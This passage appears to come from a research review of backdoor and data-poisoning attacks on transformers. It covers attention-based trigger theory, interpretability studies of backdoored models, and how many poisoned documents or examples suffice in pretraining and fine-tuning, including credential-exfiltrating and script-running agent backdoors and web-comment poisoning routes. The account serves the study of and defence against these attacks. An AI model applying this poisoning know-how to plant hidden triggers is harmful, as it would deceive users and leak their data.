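- If SNR² is much smaller than 1/n, but not too small, the model fits all the labels and is still accurate on new inputs after long enough training.
- If SNR² falls far below 1/√d, random overlaps between noise vectors swamp the class signal, and accuracy on new inputs is hard to achieve.

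The length of p explains the threshold 1/n. Fitting n examples through a signal they all share requires a p with squared length of about 1/‖μ‖². Fitting each one through its own noise requires a squared length of about n/(σ²d). These are equal when SNR² = ‖μ‖²/(σ²d) = 1/n. Above that threshold, fitting through the shared signal requires a shorter p.

Sakamoto and Sato illustrated the three cases with 20 training examples of eight tokens each, with a 20% rate of false labels:

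| Dimension d | Signal length | SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.87 |

A training accuracy of 0.8 means the model did not fit the false labels. In the middle row, SNR² is four times 1/n, yet the model fitted the false labels. The theorem gives orders of magnitude, so it can't place the boundary precisely for a dataset this small.

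The proof tracks attention through training in each kind of example. In a correctly labelled example, the class signal and the noise both push attention toward the relevant token, so attention to that token rises steadily. In a falsely labelled example, they push it in opposite directions. When the noise is stronger, training first moves attention away from the relevant token, and later onto the token that best supports the false label, which is the one with the weak signal for the wrong class.

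An example's influence on training is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the attention on its relevant token, so the influence fades as s approaches 0 or 1. Correctly labelled examples can reach this point first, leaving a few falsely labelled ones to dominate the updates for a while, so the share of false labels alone doesn't determine which way the class signal moves. Sakamoto and Sato therefore have to bound the ratio of attention weights between examples throughout training, which similar proofs for linear classifiers or two-layer networks don't require.

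A poisoned dataset also contains false labels, but these share a strong and perfectly consistent cue. The token with the weak wrong-class signal in Sakamoto and Sato's data resembles a trigger with α far below 1 that is present in every input, including clean ones. It produces no backdoor because the correctly labelled examples teach the model to prefer the relevant token. Wang and Arora's trigger is much stronger and never appears with a correct label.

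The same comparison of lengths gives a rough idea of when a model will use the trigger and when it will memorise the poisoned examples through their noise. The m poisoned examples share a signal of length α‖μ‖, so using it costs about 1/(α²‖μ‖²), while memorising them costs about m/(σ²d). The trigger is cheaper when

$$m\,\alpha^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 > 1.$$

With SNR² = 0.005, an attacker would need around 13 poisoned examples at α = 4 and around 200 at α = 1. This estimate is not a theorem, and it leaves out the relevant tokens, which oppose the false labels. It depends on the poison count m and not the fraction ρ, whereas the fraction mattered in the first-step calculation, where the trigger competes with the clean signal for attention. So even in one attention head, the count and the fraction can matter for different reasons.

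Noise is also a plausible explanation for the clean accuracy of 0.691 in Wang and Arora's third run, because in the noise-free example the damage from too much poison would be temporary. Once attention in the poisoned examples has moved to the trigger, their relevant tokens get almost no weight and stop affecting p. The poisoned examples also lose influence quickly. As Tarzanagh and colleagues point out, when attention has settled on a token with support γ, the logistic loss gives that example a gradient of size roughly γ/(1 + e^γ), which is 0.07 for γ = 4 and 0.27 for γ = 1. The clean examples would then dominate the gradient and draw attention back to the relevant tokens.

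With noise, the model can fit each clean example through that example's irrelevant tokens while the poison holds back the class signal. The clean examples then also have little influence left, and p may never learn to find the relevant token in new inputs. This happened without any attacker in the bottom row of Sakamoto and Sato's runs.

### Training time

In the benign case, Sakamoto and Sato's model fits its training data early and becomes accurate on new inputs only much later, a delay known as grokking. Their bound on the training time contains the factor exp(1/(n·SNR²)), which is about 150 when n·SNR² is 0.2 and about 22,000 when n·SNR² is 0.1.

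A similar delay could affect a backdoor. Wang and Arora's guarantees hold after enough training steps, and a model might give every poisoned training example its false label well before the trigger works on new inputs. The model could also learn the trigger before the class signal, because a strong trigger with no noise is easier to learn. Stopping training early could then produce a model with a working backdoor and poor clean accuracy.

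Sakamoto and Sato also tried real data, with 10% false labels and no triggers. They took pretrained BERT and a pretrained vision transformer, reset the weights of the last attention layer and trained only those, so that the rest of the model supplied the token vectors. This is about as close as a practical transformer comes to the one-head theory. On AG-news, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the training loss was essentially zero for every training set they tried, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 examples to 77.6% with 1,000. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy stayed near 95%, while the model fitted the larger training sets less closely. One attention layer can therefore memorise false labels in real text, but the effect on test accuracy varies a lot between datasets.

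### Clean labels, more heads and more layers

Wang and Arora's theorem covers dirty-label poisoning, but some of what would change with clean labels follows from the definition of support. In a dirty-label example, the relevant token opposes the label, so the trigger has the highest support even if α is tiny. In a clean-label example, a relevant token such as "wonderful" also supports the label, so the trigger has the highest support only if α is above 1. Below that, long training makes the model attend more to "wonderful" than to the trigger, and the poison works against the attacker.

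This fits what Kirci and Gursoy found with BERT. In the positive reviews that their rule selects, the relevant tokens only weakly support the true label or even count against it, so a weaker trigger can still be the best token. The argument assumes a fixed head that already gives the trigger a positive value. It identifies the best token but doesn't prove that gradient descent will find it.

Having several heads would make the attacker's task harder in one respect. Suppose a model adds up the outputs of twelve heads with equal weight. If one head attends only to the trigger and the other eleven attend only to the relevant token, the first contributes α and the others contribute −11 in total, so the trigger changes the answer only if α is above 11. If all twelve attend only to the trigger, any positive α is enough. Poisoned data affects all the heads equally if they start from the same point.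 Heads in working models start at different random points, so a proof would have to show how many of them end up attending to the trigger.

With several layers, tokens also no longer divide cleanly into relevant, irrelevant and trigger tokens. Earlier layers mix information from neighbouring tokens into each token's vector, so by the last layer the vector for "dreadful" may already contain information from "cf". Tarzanagh and colleagues left even one full self-attention layer, where every token attends to every other, to future work. They also left open what gradient descent does when it trains p and the head together. Their results for that case describe the best p and ν of limited length, which may differ from the ones training produces.

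Attackers have used the mechanism without such proofs. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) describes an attack that adds a term to the training loss to directly enforce the attention pattern of a backdoored model. With that term, poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for a satisfactory attack success rate. The attacker has to control the training procedure as well as the data, so the result lies outside Wang and Arora's setting, where ordinary gradient descent has to move attention to the trigger without an added term.

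## Do real backdoored transformers attend to their triggers?

Wang and Arora's theorem describes a head that attends to the trigger when one is present and to the relevant words otherwise. Researchers can look for this pattern in working models because a transformer's attention weights are easy to record. But a head may attend to a trigger without much affecting the model's answer. To test whether the backdoor works through attention, researchers have to alter the model and see whether the attack still succeeds.

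### Early evidence from BERT

In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained backdoored and clean BERT models to classify reviews as positive or negative. They called a head focused on a token if, in enough reviews, more than a set share of the tokens had their largest attention weight on that token. Then they inserted the trigger and looked for heads whose focus moved to it.

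On IMDB reviews, 79% of the backdoored models had at least one head whose attention moved from a sentiment word, such as "brilliant", to the trigger, compared with 10% of the clean models. For heads that normally focus on separators (full stops, commas and BERT's special marker tokens), the figures were 86% and 1%.

*Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, a 2023 paper from much the same group, reports the size of the attention weights. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention (only one or two heads), the trigger's average weight was 0.89 in backdoored models and 0.21 in clean ones. Across all heads, the averages were 0.125 and 0.042. On inputs without the trigger, attention was almost identical in the two kinds of model. This matches what token selection predicts, though only in a few heads.

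The theorem is less accurate about which tokens lose attention to the trigger. It predicts that they are the words that carry the true class, but in the IMDB models, an average of 14 of the heads that moved to the trigger had focused on separators, 7 on other neutral words and only 5 on sentiment words.

Lyu and colleagues then removed every head whose focus had moved. Accuracy on triggered IMDB reviews rose by about 31 percentage points. The attack had been working about 97% of the time, so the models still misclassified roughly two thirds of triggered reviews, which is worse than guessing between two labels. On the other three datasets, accuracy rose by 22 to 32 points. They call the shift in attention the main cause of the backdoor behaviour, but these results only support calling it one cause. Removing a head also removes whatever else it does, so even the 31-point gain may not come entirely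 from removing attention to the trigger.

Separator heads mattered most. Removing them alone gained 22 points, compared with 2 for removing the heads that had focused on sentiment words. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger because there are more separator heads, but the gain per head was also larger, at about 1.6 points compared with 0.4.

A defender who only wants to detect backdoors doesn't need to know the cause. Lyu and colleagues built a detector that tries candidate trigger words and checks whether any of them captures a model's attention. It correctly classified 94% to 97% of models as backdoored or clean.

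### Attention that outlasts the backdoor

More recent measurements in larger models distinguish attention to the trigger from attack success more clearly. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two open language models to follow instructions. In 20% of the training examples, they inserted the trigger "cf" and replaced the answer with a refusal. They later removed the backdoor by planting additional triggers and then training the models to respond normally to them.

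| | Llama2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention on "cf", backdoored | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Average attention on "cf", after the defence | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Attack success, backdoored | 88% | 42% |
| Attack success, after the defence | 2% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B attended more to the trigger than Llama2-7B did, but the attack worked only half as often on Qwen3-8B. The defence removed the backdoor from Qwen3-8B but left about nine tenths of its attention to the trigger.

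Kim and Lee's defence reduced the share of heads focused on "cf", by Lyu and colleagues' definition, to about 20%, and they conclude that it suppresses attention to the trigger. But the average weight on "cf" fell only slightly, which suggests that the defence mostly changed what the model does with the trigger after attending to it. In Wang and Arora's notation, the attention vector p would have changed little while the trigger's value, ν·x, changed a lot. Wang and Arora's model can't represent this because it keeps ν fixed. Kim and Lee also didn't include an unpoisoned model in their attention comparison, so part of the weight on "cf" may be what any model gives to an odd string.

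A more direct test is to disable a head's selectivity and leave the rest of the head intact. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Backdoor Collapse*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor triggered by "Current year 2024". They made one head at a time spread its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. In the layers most important to the backdoor, this reduced attack success by 40% on average, so selective attention helps to cause the behaviour.

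However, the smallest reduction was 39.8% and the largest 43.2%, so it hardly mattered which head the researchers flattened. If one or two heads specialised in finding the trigger, flattening those should cause a much larger reduction than flattening the others. Perhaps every head in these layers contributes about equally, or perhaps flattening any of them disrupts the whole layer. Measuring how the same flattening affects ordinary answers would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also doesn't show that these heads were selecting the trigger.

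The backdoor's location was not stable either. The critical layer for the original trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4 after Lin and colleagues planted more backdoors in the same model.

### Triggers that borrow existing circuits

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what a trigger does inside a language model. It uses GAPERON, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another, to look for the attention heads responsible.

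For the French trigger, they first ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger and recorded each head's average output. Then they ran it on the same kind of input with a fake trigger, made of other Latin words that split into the same number of tokens. During this second run, they replaced one head's output with its average from the real-trigger runs. If y is the first token of the correct French continuation, the head's effect is

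$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, head replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger}).$$

A large Δ means the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one. Next, they left out triggers and compared passages in French with the same passages in English. This identified the heads that normally signal which language the model should write in.

They took the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across the three model sizes and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared between three and six heads. Two random lists would give an index below 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German.

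The poison probably did not create these language heads, because many of the same heads handle Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers. Lasnier and colleagues also examined the head with the strongest overlap in each model. Its average output after a trigger resembled its average output after real text in the same language, with cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model (0.13).

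The triggers therefore seem to activate components that the model already uses to choose its output language. If so, the poisoned examples only have to teach the model to activate those components in response to three Latin words.

Recognising the trigger and acting on it also happen in different layers. Information about the trigger usually gathers at its last token within the first quarter of the layers, while the heads with the largest effects are mostly in the upper layers.

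A one-head model can't divide the work this way. Its output is the sign of a weighted sum of token values. The softmax's positive denominator doesn't affect that sign, so each token adds a fixed amount to the sum, whatever other tokens the input contains. The model therefore can't distinguish a three-word sequence from the same three words scattered through the text. It also has no separate language component that a backdoor could reuse. A theory of reuse would need a model with at least one part that recognises the trigger and another already shaped by training on clean data.

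The patching experiments also don't show that the shared heads attend to the trigger, because they replaced what the heads output, not where they attend. Lasnier and colleagues also removed the shared heads and compared the effect with that of removing random ones. Removing the shared heads made the models noticeably worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that GAPERON has other ways to produce the same behaviour because it was trained on a great deal of French. The model also changes language without a backdoor, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components too.

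*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies the same kind of language-switching backdoor in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, could suppress the language switch, and activating selected features could make the model write in the target language without a trigger. High attention on a trigger may likewise show only that the model has detected it.

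### Triggers spread over many tokens

Even when the trigger is one particular word, a model may learn something broader than selecting that token. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses in backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In Wang and Arora's model, position makes no difference at all, but another word can act as the trigger only if its vector points partly in the same direction as the trigger's. The paper's result also needs to be compared with how often the model answers harmful requests without any trigger.

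Some triggers have no characteristic word. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, point out that a trigger spread over a sentence does not concentrate attention on one token. In backdoored Llama2 models, they instead found higher similarity between heads in how the generated words attended to the prompt. With a sentence structure as the trigger, the 99th percentile of cosine similarity between heads rose from 0.89 on clean inputs to 0.97 on triggered ones. With an inserted-word trigger, it rose from 0.91 to 0.99.

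So the trigger can change attention without any one token attracting it. This comparison shows only a correlation, and the generated words differ between clean and triggered inputs, which may make the heads look more alike. Jin and colleagues' defence does intervene on attention, pushing that of suspicious heads towards that of safe ones. But they combine this with further fine-tuning, so a lower attack success rate doesn't show how much the change in attention contributed.

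Images allow a neater comparison, because a vision transformer's tokens are image patches and an attacker can place the same square inside one patch or across several. In 2023, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *You Are Catching My Attention*, compared one such transformer, DeiT, with ResNet, a convolutional network, which builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. They poisoned 10% of the data with either a white square or a picture blended faintly into the whole image. The blended picture had a strength of 2% or 4% in training and 20% at test time. These were the attack success rates:

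| Trigger in training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square filling one patch | 91.5% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Same square across four patches | 92.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Blended picture, 2% strength | 94.8% | 94.7% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Blended picture, 4% strength | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

The transformers were slightly more vulnerable when the square filled exactly one patch, but its alignment barely affected the convolutional networks. The faintest blended trigger mostly failed on the transformers. This fits token selection, since a faint change to every patch leaves no single patch for attention to select.

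But at twice that strength, the blended trigger succeeded more than 91% of the time, so a transformer can learn a trigger that has no token of its own. The square across four patches fits the theory even less well. It did not shift attention effectively in Yuan and colleagues' attention maps, yet the attack still worked at least 91% of the time.

*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of attention by changing the architecture. With standard networks, attack success averaged 57.6% on the transformer ViT-Base and 39.8% on ResNet-50 across three attacks, two with patch triggers and one that slightly warps the whole image. Replacing the self-attention layers of a smaller transformer with layers that mix patches using fixed learned weights lowered attack success from 50.9% to 37.4% and clean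 accuracy from 78.2% to 72.7%.

This is causal evidence that an architecture with attention is more vulnerable in this setting, but it doesn't test Wang and Arora's mechanism. Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final linear layer on the poisoned data, so this training could not have changed any head to attend to the trigger. Attention must have made the attack easier through features already learned from clean images.

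### A trigger with no token to select

The hardest case for token selection is a backdoor triggered by the input's length, because a triggered input contains no special word, phrase or style. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted such backdoors in four recent open language models. The attacks succeeded about 97% to 100% of the time in their main tests, and accuracy on other inputs stayed close to that of clean models.

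To find out what the backdoor responds to, Wen and colleagues changed the position information given to one of the models without changing the words. The results pointed to the relative positions of tokens, which the model uses to compute attention scores, and ruled out the physical length of the input and the absolute positions of its tokens. Attention therefore seems to contribute to this backdoor, but not by selecting a trigger token.

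Wang and Arora's model can't have a backdoor of this kind. Duplicating every token in an input splits each token's attention weight equally between its two copies, so the output stays the same. Whatever data it was trained on, the model must give the same answer when a review is pasted in twice as when it appears once. Position information would remove this restriction, but the theorem covers only tokens whose vectors don't depend on where they appear.

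## How many poisoned documents does a language model need, and does theory predict it?

Wang and Arora's theorem, like most of the theory, sets conditions on the poison fraction ρ. If an attack's success depends on ρ, larger datasets protect large language models, because an attacker has to write a fixed share of the corpus. At ρ = 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues succeeded with about 420,000 in a corpus of that size.

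### Seventy-two pretraining runs

The researchers trained transformers with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of text. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

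Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is measurable only after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

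They measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 with the trigger corresponded to noticeably garbled text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which processed an average of about a billion clean tokens between poisoned documents. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training across model sizes, especially with 500 documents, so its success seems to depend on how many poisoned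 documents a model has processed.

In most of these runs, model size and clean data grew together, so the dilution of the poison by more clean data could have been cancelled out by larger models learning more from each example. The runs with half and double the data partly test this, because they varied the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size and gave similar results. They don't rule out some cancellation over the full twentyfold range.

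An attacker who needs 250 documents in a corpus has to post many more, since most web text never reaches the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of surviving collection and filtering. At that rate, the attacker would have to plant comments on about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting.

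Very small poison counts had already worked on models that match images with captions. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) made such a model misclassify one chosen image 40% of the time by poisoning three of 3 million training examples. On a dataset five times as large, 15 poisoned examples succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison, but this is weak evidence that the required count stays constant as datasets grow, since five times as much poison produced half the success. These attacks also had no trigger. The paper's backdoor attack, which had to work on any image carrying a small patch, needed 300 poisoned images out of 3 million to succeed 50% of the time.

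### Batches, timing and learning rate

To test more conditions with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from halfway through its original run. The attack was meant to make the model switch from English to German when it saw a trigger of three Latin words. Over 300 training steps, they varied ρ from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained poison and how much poison each one held. (A batch here is the 1,024 examples that the model processes before each update of its parameters.) Runs with different values of ρ had similar attack success rates once they had processed the same number of poisoned examples.

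However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches. The researchers suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so packing many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them. When they used batches made up entirely of poison, the attack became strong after only four updates, or about 4,100 poisoned examples. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered through a web corpus, nearly every one falls in a different batch, so the number of documents is almost the same as the number of poisoned updates. The pretraining runs therefore can't show which of the two matters.

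Those four batches were enough whether the model had already processed 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. Clean text after the poison, however, slowly reduced attack success, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps in one experiment. Backdoors also faded at different speeds depending on how the poison was mixed in, even though attack success had started near 100% in every case.

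The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them, and found that increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. In a similar experiment, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for attack success to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

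They also searched for simple formulas that fit the results. For Llama, the search produced

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{m}}.$$

According to this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples. For Pythia, the fitted formula didn't contain n. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas could fit the same points about as well, so these formulas summarize the data and shouldn't be extended far beyond it.

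Two details of the fine-tuning experiments limit the conclusion. For every poisoned example, which contained a harmful request with the trigger, the Llama datasets included one in which the model refused a harmful request without it, so harmless instructions were the only clean data that grew independently of the poison. The position of the poison also mattered, since 100,000 clean examples reduced attack success almost to zero when they came after all the poison, but not when the poison was mixed evenly among them.

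The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate (the size of each update) sixteenfold reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

### Harmful actions need more poison

Gibberish and German outputs are easy to measure, but an attacker is more likely to want a model to take a harmful action. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to complete software tasks by issuing commands. When the system date was in 2026, the backdoored model added a second command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

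Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the threshold was much higher than for the language switch. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. Chance mattered a lot near the threshold. Four runs with the same data sizes and almost identical training losses had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

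Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed at or below 2%. Poisoned examples never come close to outnumbering clean ones in pretraining, but they can in a small fine-tuning dataset.

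The clearest contrary result comes from a pretraining study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used clean data to turn them into command-line assistants. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant download and run a script from the attacker's website. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted the request as a success for the attack if any attempt contained the command.

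These results are for a trigger of ten rare punctuation marks, measured after all the clean training. The poisoned documents described the association between trigger and command in ordinary prose.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15B tokens | 1.7B model, 40B tokens | 4B model, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

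With another trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic", 250 documents also produced no successes in models of any size, so 250 documents are not always enough. But the comparison with Souly and colleagues is loose. The poisoned documents were about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The command is also a more specific output than gibberish, and the backdoor had to survive three stages of clean training in a conversation format that did not appear in the poisoned documents. When Souly and colleagues trained their own backdoored models on German questions with English answers, attack success fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in Pythia.

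The bottom row of the table doesn't show a constant count either, since the same 50,000 documents worked far better on the middle model than on the others. But each figure comes from a single run, and separate runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at ρ = 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, which is too much noise to tell whether the required count grows with the corpus.

Model size had a clearer effect when Hu and colleagues held both the corpus and the poison fixed. When they poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens and used the file-path trigger, attack success averaged 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. This makes it more plausible that model size helped to offset dilution in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

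The largest of these open models with a pretraining backdoor are the GAPERON models from the last section. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the triggers switched the language 90% to 91% of the time in the smallest model and at least 99% of the time in the 24-billion-parameter model, after training on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers used about 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger, roughly a hundred times Souly and colleagues' 250, so the result shows that such backdoors survive at this scale but not how few poisoned samples they need.

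### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data if the two started out identical. Each of the 5,000 poisoned prompts included the name "Michael". A model trained on these examples alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists with other names or no name, it answered 72% of questions from "Michael" in German, and none of the others.

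The extra training steps don't explain the change, because training on the poison alone for just as long had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poison alone is ambiguous. The number task and the name always occur together, so the model could associate German with either, and the task is more prominent. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't the cause. Unrelated instructions don't show this, and replacing all the clean number lists with them eliminated the effect.

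They describe this with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. If there are m poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the trigger evokes is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/m + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c, both measured in examples, describe how strongly training resists associating the trait with the task (a) and with the trigger (c). As clean data accumulates, the last term vanishes and L approaches m/(m + c), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples, m. With the illustrative value c = 1,500, this limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.14 for 250.

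The real models only partly followed this formula. With 500 poisoned examples, the best rate of German answers was between 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean examples, but at most 2% when there were 200,000. At that size, fewer than one batch in three contained any poisoned examples. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the rate stayed between 42% and 62% with up to 400,000 clean examples, so the attack seems to withstand dilution if there are enough poisoned examples.

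Souly and colleagues' hypothesis about successive updates does not predict the effect of batch size. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 failed, while four of the six runs with batches of 128 or 256 produced some German. Smaller batches spread the same poison over more updates, which should have made the attack easier if only the number of poisoned updates mattered.

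### What the theories imply for a larger corpus

Suppose an attacker has planted a working backdoor and the clean data then grows twentyfold, about as much as it does between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. Each theory implies how much more poison, or how much stronger a trigger, the attacker would need.

| Analysis | Poison count, same trigger | Trigger strength, same count |
|---|---|---|
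| Manoj and Blum, fixed model size | unchanged | unchanged |
| Manoj and Blum, model growing with the data | at least ×20 | does not enter |
| Wang and colleagues' upper bound, 10 coordinates | ×12 | not calculated |
| Linear classifier of Seddik and Seddik | ×20 | ×4.5 |
| Feature learner of Seddik and Seddik | ×20 | ×2.1 |
| First training step of an attention head | ×20 | ×2.7 |
| Regression model of Clarke and colleagues, ample clean data | unchanged | unchanged |
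| Measured by Souly and colleagues | about unchanged | same trigger used |

For an idealised learner, the number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum prove sufficient does not depend on the amount of clean data. But that number grows at least in proportion to a transformer's parameter count, so it rises at least 22-fold between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In experiments, the number needed did not grow over that range. This does not contradict the theorem, which only gives a sufficient number, but the theorem can't explain why larger models need no more poison.

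Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the error for triggered inputs was already uninformative for 250 poisoned examples in a million, and it gets looser as clean data is added while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed. It is therefore compatible with any outcome, including the one Souly and colleagues observed.

Seddik and Seddik present their analysis as the theoretical counterpart of Souly and colleagues' finding. If the corpus grows 20-fold while the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, the trigger must be 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times stronger in their feature learner and 20^(1/2) ≈ 4.5 times stronger in their linear model. This makes a constant number of poisoned documents less surprising but doesn't predict it, because the required trigger strength still grows with the corpus.

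The gap is larger than these factors suggest, because Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. For a fixed trigger strength α, keeping ρα⁴ constant means keeping ρ constant, so the poison count has to grow in proportion to the data, as in the linear model. In Seddik and Seddik's example with S = 1.5, an attack that worked 90% of the time would work only 16% of the time in the larger corpus. Feature learning reduces the poison needed at the start, but the attack still weakens as clean data dilutes the poison, unless the trigger also gets stronger.

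Larger models might represent a rare trigger more distinctly, which would increase its effective strength even with the same text. An increase by a factor of 2.1 does not seem implausible, but it would have to coincide with the growth of the data to keep the number of poisoned documents constant. Seddik and Seddik leave to future work the case of training on finite samples, where a count could enter the formulas.

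Wang and Arora's theorem has the same difficulty. Its minimum trigger strength rises as the poison fraction ρ falls, so a trigger of fixed strength fails the condition once ρ is small enough. In the simplified calculation of the first training step, the trigger outweighs the relevant word when ρα³ is greater than about 1, where α is the trigger's strength relative to the class signal. At the poison fractions in Souly and colleagues' experiments, α would have to be about 31 for the smallest model and about 85 for the largest.

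But the first step exaggerates the advantage of clean data, because clean examples lose influence once the model fits them. The fraction did not matter in two other calculations for the same attention head, one for very long training without noise and one for memorisation through noise. However, both describe a model that fits every example, while a language model in pretraining usually processes each document only once or a few times and doesn't fit them all.

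### When the count should matter

The theories disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what clean data does to the trigger. A simple calculation shows how. Let h be the strength of the association between the trigger and the attacker's output, starting at 0 and complete at 1. Suppose the model processes one example at a time, each poisoned example closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, and clean examples leave h alone because they don't contain the trigger. After m poisoned examples,

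$$h = 1-(1-\eta)^m.$$

The amount of clean data does not appear. This could describe a trigger like Souly and colleagues', which hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. Now suppose that each clean example also erases a small fraction κ of the association. The roughly n/m clean examples between two poisoned ones then multiply h by e^(−κn/m). Once κn/m is large, the backdoor fades before the next poisoned example reinforces it, and the poison fraction matters again.

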